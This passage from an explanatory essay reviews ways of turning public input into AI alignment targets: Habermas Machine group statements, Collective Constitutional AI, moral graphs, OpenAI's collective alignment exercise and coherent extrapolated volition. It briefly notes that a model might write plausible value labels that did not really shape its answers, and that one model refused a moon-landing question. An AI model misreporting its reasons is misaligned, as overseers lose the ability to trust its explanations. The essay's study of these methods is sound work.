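A group statement is closer to this restricted version. The Habermas Machine's statements were less than half as long as the unrestricted replies, there was no back-and-forth, and the machine's task was to express the group's view rather than change anyone's mind. The persuasion results therefore don't show that people endorse group statements because of the writing.

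They don't rule it out either, because even the restricted AI matched coached experts. Groups in the Habermas Machine study converged about as much when they preferred an amateur's statement, but that study used Chinchilla, a far older model than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This problem probably affects the moral graph's generated stories more, because each one argues for a change of values.

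AI's advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue, so persuasive writing may be a bigger risk on unfamiliar topics. Organisers could test for this effect by reducing a group statement to a plain list of its commitments and asking participants whether they still endorse it. A large drop in support would suggest that some of the original support was due to the writing.

### Safeguards and their limits

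#### A final vote by people

Fish and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require anyone to trust the model. Once the process has produced a slate, participants vote on it and on one another's statements. The organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements shows that it violates BJR. Otherwise, they repeat the process or choose a slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the participants' statements. With this check, the result would be no worse than that of a process without a model, even if someone had completely corrupted the model.

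This is the strongest of the available safeguards, but it has several gaps:

- It tests the slate only against statements that participants wrote, so it can't detect a missing compromise that nobody thought of.
- With 100 people and five statements, a complaint needs 20 people. The ten newcomers would get no protection.
- Each of the 100 people would have to rate about 105 texts. If a model fills in some of the ratings to save time, the organisers are trusting a model again.
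- A bloc of 20 people could sink a fair slate by giving all its statements low ratings and one of their own a high rating.

Fish and colleagues didn't run this check in their abortion study, where the second group of participants rated only statements written by GPT-4o.

#### Publishing prompts and data

If organisers publish the prompts, drafts and opinions, outsiders can look for loaded instructions and check whether small changes alter the result. Publishing the code would also make it much riskier for the operator to give a secret bonus to drafts that support the council's plan, as long as the published code is the code that ran. Fish and colleagues published their participants' full responses, and the Habermas Machine's questions and data are also public.

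Political opinions are sensitive, and people may write less honestly if they expect publication. Repeating a run may be impossible because companies can change the models they host. Shao therefore archived the agents' transcripts instead of promising that others could reproduce them exactly. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run a mediator. An organisation that wants a particular answer is a poor choice, however much it publishes.

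#### Comparing several models

Running the same opinions through several models can expose a bias that only one of them has. In the parliamentary debates, for example, a comparison would reveal that Claude favoured early speakers and Gemma 3 favoured late ones. But it won't expose a bias that the models share. In the American summary study, every model was worse at representing people who thought their view was unusual, so agreement between the models would not have shown that their summaries were fair.

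#### Keeping dissents

Organisers can publish objections next to the group statement, in the objectors' own words. This takes little effort and works for groups of any size, including those too small to block a slate. Organisers also don't have to rely on the model to describe people whose views it may have got wrong. The ten newcomers could say that they had asked for translated forms and that the statement left this out.

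Participants would have to notice an omission before they could correct it, and the low number of corrections on Habermolt suggests that many people won't check. Organisers should therefore ask every participant before publication whether the text leaves out anything they consider essential.

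## Can the results tell an AI system how to behave?

Suppose every member of a group endorses a statement that the police may scan crowds only with a warrant. A user then asks a chatbot to help write a speech in favour of unrestricted scanning. The statement is about the police, so it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write the speech, refuse, or add the other side's arguments, and the group's members may well disagree about that.

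Before a collective result can shape a model, someone has to turn it into an alignment target. Klingefjord and colleagues define this as a data structure that developers can convert into an objective function, a score the model is trained to increase. They divide the work into three stages: eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on the target.

### What a good target needs

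Klingefjord and colleagues propose six criteria. The first three concern how well the target steers a model, and the others concern whether the public could accept it and protect it from manipulation:

- Fine-grained: it gives useful guidance in particular situations. Doctors and parents face different moral problems, so a few general principles aren't enough.
- Generalisable: its values still help in situations that nobody asked participants about, including some that no human has faced, such as talking to hundreds of millions of people at once.
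- Scalable: adding participants makes the values wiser and more precise, instead of pulling them towards the average.
- Robust: campaigners, wealthy interests and hackers find it hard to bend the target to their own ends.
- Legitimate: the people whom the model affects recognise and endorse the values in the target.
- Auditable: people can trace a response back to the value behind it, and trace that value back to the participants who contributed it.

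Legitimacy depends partly on whether the organisers asked the right people and counted their input properly, and partly on whether the results are good. A vote can include everyone but collects little detail. Court judgments are detailed, but a small elite writes them. Klingefjord and colleagues want a target for AI behaviour that is as inclusive as a vote and as specific as a court judgment.

They accept that a vague target might work. Developers could ask a model to judge its own answers by a word such as "wise" and rely on what it had already learned about wisdom. But they object that nobody could then find out which values the model was applying, or whether those values were better than average. Experiments by Kundu and colleagues, cited in *C3AI* (2025), give some support to both sides. A few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while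 specific principles gave finer control.

The criteria come from the researchers who proposed the moral graph, so it isn't surprising that the moral graph does well on them. The criteria mostly describe the target itself, so a target could do well on nearly all of them even if training failed to make the model follow it.

### A constitution written by the public

Constitutional AI is a training method used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model uses these principles to choose the better of two responses, and its choices replace some of the human ratings otherwise used to train the chatbot.

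*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out people who might be affected by chatbots but had not followed the subject.

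Getting from the participants' statements to a constitution took five steps:

1. Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start things off.
2. The researchers removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. This reduced 1,127 statements to 275.
3. They ranked the rest by Polis's bridging score, which multiplies the estimated agreement in each opinion group.
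4. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them by hand. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The cut-off score was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). A statement with unanimous support in one group still needed 72% in the other. Many statements met this demanding standard or came close, and the median score was 0.70, so the participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave.

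*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose would govern. Bridging partly addresses this, since a 60% majority can't outvote the other 40% if that minority forms an opinion group. But bridging protects only the groups that the software detects. If a tenth of each group rejects a principle, the principle still scores about 0.81 and goes into the constitution. Those people may all object for the same reason, such as a religious belief, without showing up as a group on the map.

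The researchers also gave every principle equal weight and left the model to settle conflicts between them. One principle is to choose the friendliest response, and another is to choose the most objective one. If a user shares a hopeless business plan, the model has to put one principle ahead of the other, and the participants never voted on which should come first.

### How the public's model differed

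Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so that any differences between the models would come from the principles. About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described what a model should do more often than what it should avoid.

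The two models were similarly capable. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly and the standard model 72.4%. On school maths problems, the public model scored 85.6% and the standard model 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful.

The raters also compared the models for safety, and the difference was barely statistically significant. It corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. However, the paper labels the score "harmfulness" in its results table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it isn't clear which model the raters judged safer.

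The clearest improvement was on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

Another test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model, which was trained on the public's wishes, resembled every political group less than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with its principles about impartiality. The result makes sense, since people may hold strong political views and still not want a chatbot to have any. It also means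 that developers can't work out how people want a model to behave just by surveying their opinions.

The researchers then looked for differences in individual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model refused to answer, while the public model explained the evidence that it was real. But the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences, after reading both constitutions, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in normal use.

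None of these tests measured how closely the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* identified it as an open question in 2025. Paid raters recruited separately from the participants compared the models, so the ratings can't show whether the participants would have recognised the result as what they asked for. Because the standard model used a constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, the comparison also can't show how much public input shapes Anthropic's current one.

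### Training on a moral graph

A moral graph gives a developer more information than a list of principles, because each arrow comes with a context. Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on a moral graph.

One way to use the results is to score an AI system's replies against a single value. A language model reads the conversation and identifies the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". A program looks up the highest-ranked values card for that context. Human raters or another language model then judge how well several possible replies follow the card, and training favours the better ones. The process repeats at every turn because the context can change. A girl asking about abortion might begin with a practical question and then start to panic, and a different card could then apply.

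The other way uses the ranking of the values. A language model writes a reply based on each value that fits the context. The program then pairs the replies and, in each pair, marks the reply based on the wiser value as better. A reward model learns from these pairs. Any mistakes in the ranking would carry over into training, including the odd results PageRank can produce when two wiser values split their support.

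Tying values to contexts might also make training less likely to push one value too far. A model rewarded only for respecting autonomy might keep telling a panicking user that the decision is hers. Klingefjord and colleagues expect contexts to limit this problem, though they accept that it could still happen within a single context.

They also point out that a good value for a person may be a poor one for a chatbot. Participants said what they would pay attention to when replying to the girl, but a chatbot can't go with her to an appointment as a friend could.

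#### Was the promised model built?

In 2024 the institute released a model that was rather different from the one its researchers had said they were training. According to the model card for the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on artificial conversations in which users asked harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory questions. A language model identified what would be worth paying attention to in each case and wrote a reply based on that.

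The finished model labels parts of its answers with the considerations that are supposed to have inspired them. In the model card's example, it labels a sentence about extreme sports with the feeling of being fully alive and present in the moment. These labels make the answers easier to inspect, but a model can learn to write plausible labels even when those considerations didn't influence its wording.

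The considerations came from a language model, and no participants had voted on which were wiser, so testing the model can't show whether people prefer a chatbot guided by a democratic moral graph. The institute asked 78 crowdworkers to judge the model's answers and saw some encouraging signs, but described the evidence as far from conclusive. Klingefjord had planned an academic paper as part of the project, but according to the model card, no paper accompanies the model.

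No one seems to have published a test of a model trained on a moral graph that participants voted on. In late 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed "few existing implementations" among the problems with structured models of value in general. The moral graph is so far a detailed proposal for an alignment target, and its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

### Can opposed statements guide one model?

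A slate is harder to train on because its statements can contradict one another, as they did in the abortion study. Training a model to agree with all of them would reward opposite answers to the same question.

Assigning each statement to a context works when people disagree because they have different situations in mind. One parent may be thinking about a child who won't do homework and another about a child who is grieving, and a model can be firm in the first case and gentle in the second. The method doesn't help when a user asks whether abortion should be legal, because both sides' statements apply to that question.

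A model could instead adapt to the user by predicting which statement that person would rate highest and answering accordingly. This would suit someone who asks for advice from within their own faith. On political questions, though, it would mostly tell people what they already believe, and a wrong guess could be insulting. Adapting to the user also can't settle requests that affect other people. For example, whether a chatbot should help someone track a former partner shouldn't depend on the asker's values. Klingefjord and colleagues mention separate personalised models as one response to conflicts that a moral graph can't resolve, but such models would have the same difficulty.

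The best use of a slate is to present several views. A model could set out the main positions on abortion law and report how many survey respondents supported each one. This would give the user a fair picture of the disagreement without requiring the model to take a side.

Sometimes a model has to act. Suppose a school uses an AI system to answer pupils' messages, and a pupil writes that she is considering an abortion. The system either informs her parents or it doesn't, and describing both points of view won't settle which. A lottery weighted by public support would be proportional over many cases, but it could treat two pupils in the same position differently by chance. The school needs a rule and someone who can be held responsible for it. A slate can show the people writing the rule what they will have to weigh.

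### What OpenAI does with public input

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step towards broader public input. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in ways to collect public feedback, including a research effort called collective alignment.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports one such exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts for which the best response was debatable, and explained their choices. Judging actual responses instead of writing principles avoids a weakness of the Anthropic experiment, where people could agree on a principle while imagining different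 behaviour.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec.

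The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The automated method could handle far more data but missed some subtle points. In one conversation, only the researcher's method revealed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

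OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. The company says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. This was a fairly open consultation, since OpenAI published the data, but it didn't check the final proposals with participants, so they didn't have the final say that a group endorsing a statement would have.

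OpenAI also says that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and that later work could define several defaults based on different value systems. This would be much like taking a slate of statements and making a version of the model for each one. Someone would still have to decide which users get which version and what limits apply to all versions.

Other critics object to how the target is written. The Meaning Alignment Institute says in *Model Integrity and Character* that OpenAI has committed itself to compliance through a long list of binary rules, and that AI systems will face situations their rulebooks never anticipated. OpenAI says the Spec contains background values as well as rules. Edelman and colleagues think that both rules and values cause trouble when written as plain text, and give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.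 This failure is plausible, but these critics haven't yet shown that a model trained on their own format would avoid it.

### What people would want if they knew more

All of these projects start from what people say now. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a far more ambitious target called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He described it, in a passage that Klingefjord and colleagues quote, as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together.

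"Extrapolated" means that the AI system works out how people's wishes would change under those conditions. A resident might support unrestricted facial recognition because she believes the software is equally accurate for everyone. If she would oppose it after learning that the software is less accurate for some people, her extrapolated wish is to oppose it. "Coherent" means that the system relies on the wishes that people would come to share. If residents would still be divided after learning everything relevant, CEV gives no clear instruction on the matter.

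A whole society can agree on something terrible, and the proposal addresses this weakness of present agreement. In a slave-owning society, an AI system with a target based only on citizens' opinions could have been required to help maintain slavery.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that it isn't clear how an AI system would work out people's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In their view, CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes the system has to infer from their behaviour. Nobody could inspect the result, so a serious mistake might go unnoticed. They would rather write down what people care about now, in a form that others can check.

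This is a strong objection to giving the job to an AI system, but a record of what people care about now will include their mistakes. The moral graph is an attempt to deal with this by asking participants which changes in values would be a gain in wisdom. The target can then go beyond the values most people currently hold, but only as far as participants can recognise an improvement when they read about one.

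### Present, predicted and idealised agreement

Suppose 100 residents consider a rule that lets the police scan crowds if they have a warrant. When asked, 70 endorse it. A model that has read their earlier opinions predicts that 78 would. If all 100 spent a month studying the software's errors and the crimes it had helped to solve, 45 would endorse it. None of these figures can stand in for the others, because each answers a different question:

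| | Question | How to find a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Present agreement | Do people endorse this text? | Ask them about concrete cases that it covers |
| Predicted rating | How would this person rate the text? | Ask the person |
| Moral graph | Would someone who moved from this value to that one become wiser? | Ask other people, with the story reversed |
| CEV | What would people want if they knew more and thought better? | No direct test, because nobody is in that position |

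A predicted rating is a substitute for asking people. If the model predicts that a resident will give the rule a 6 and she gives it a 2, the prediction is wrong. With idealised agreement, her answer no longer settles the matter, because she might change her mind if she knew more. That may be true, but an operator who wants a particular result could dismiss any objection this way, and the people overruled could not prove that they had already thought about it enough.

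There may not even be a single answer to what she would want. She might distrust reports of the software's successes if she first read about an innocent man it had misidentified, but think its benefits outweighed that mistake if she first read about a murder it had helped to solve. Whoever decides how to extrapolate her views could then influence the result. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to follow people's wishes, but this is somewhat circular, since those wishes would need extrapolating too.

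The Habermas Machine uses predicted agreement to discard most of its drafts, but participants then vote on the rest, so they can reject drafts the model misjudged. With an AI system trained on predicted or idealised agreement, people might never get such a vote.

OpenAI's internal review raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against risks the participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI also notes that people judged sexual content without weighing children's safety. The participants might well have changed their answers if they had considered these risks, but OpenAI didn't ask them again.

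Asking participants would be a practical alternative to guessing. A developer could give a random sample of them the missing information and the best arguments on each side, let them discuss it, and ask for their rankings again. The new answers would still show what participants agree on now, and would fall well short of Yudkowsky's ideal. But participants could challenge the information they received, and before changing the model, the developer could publish how many of them had changed their minds.
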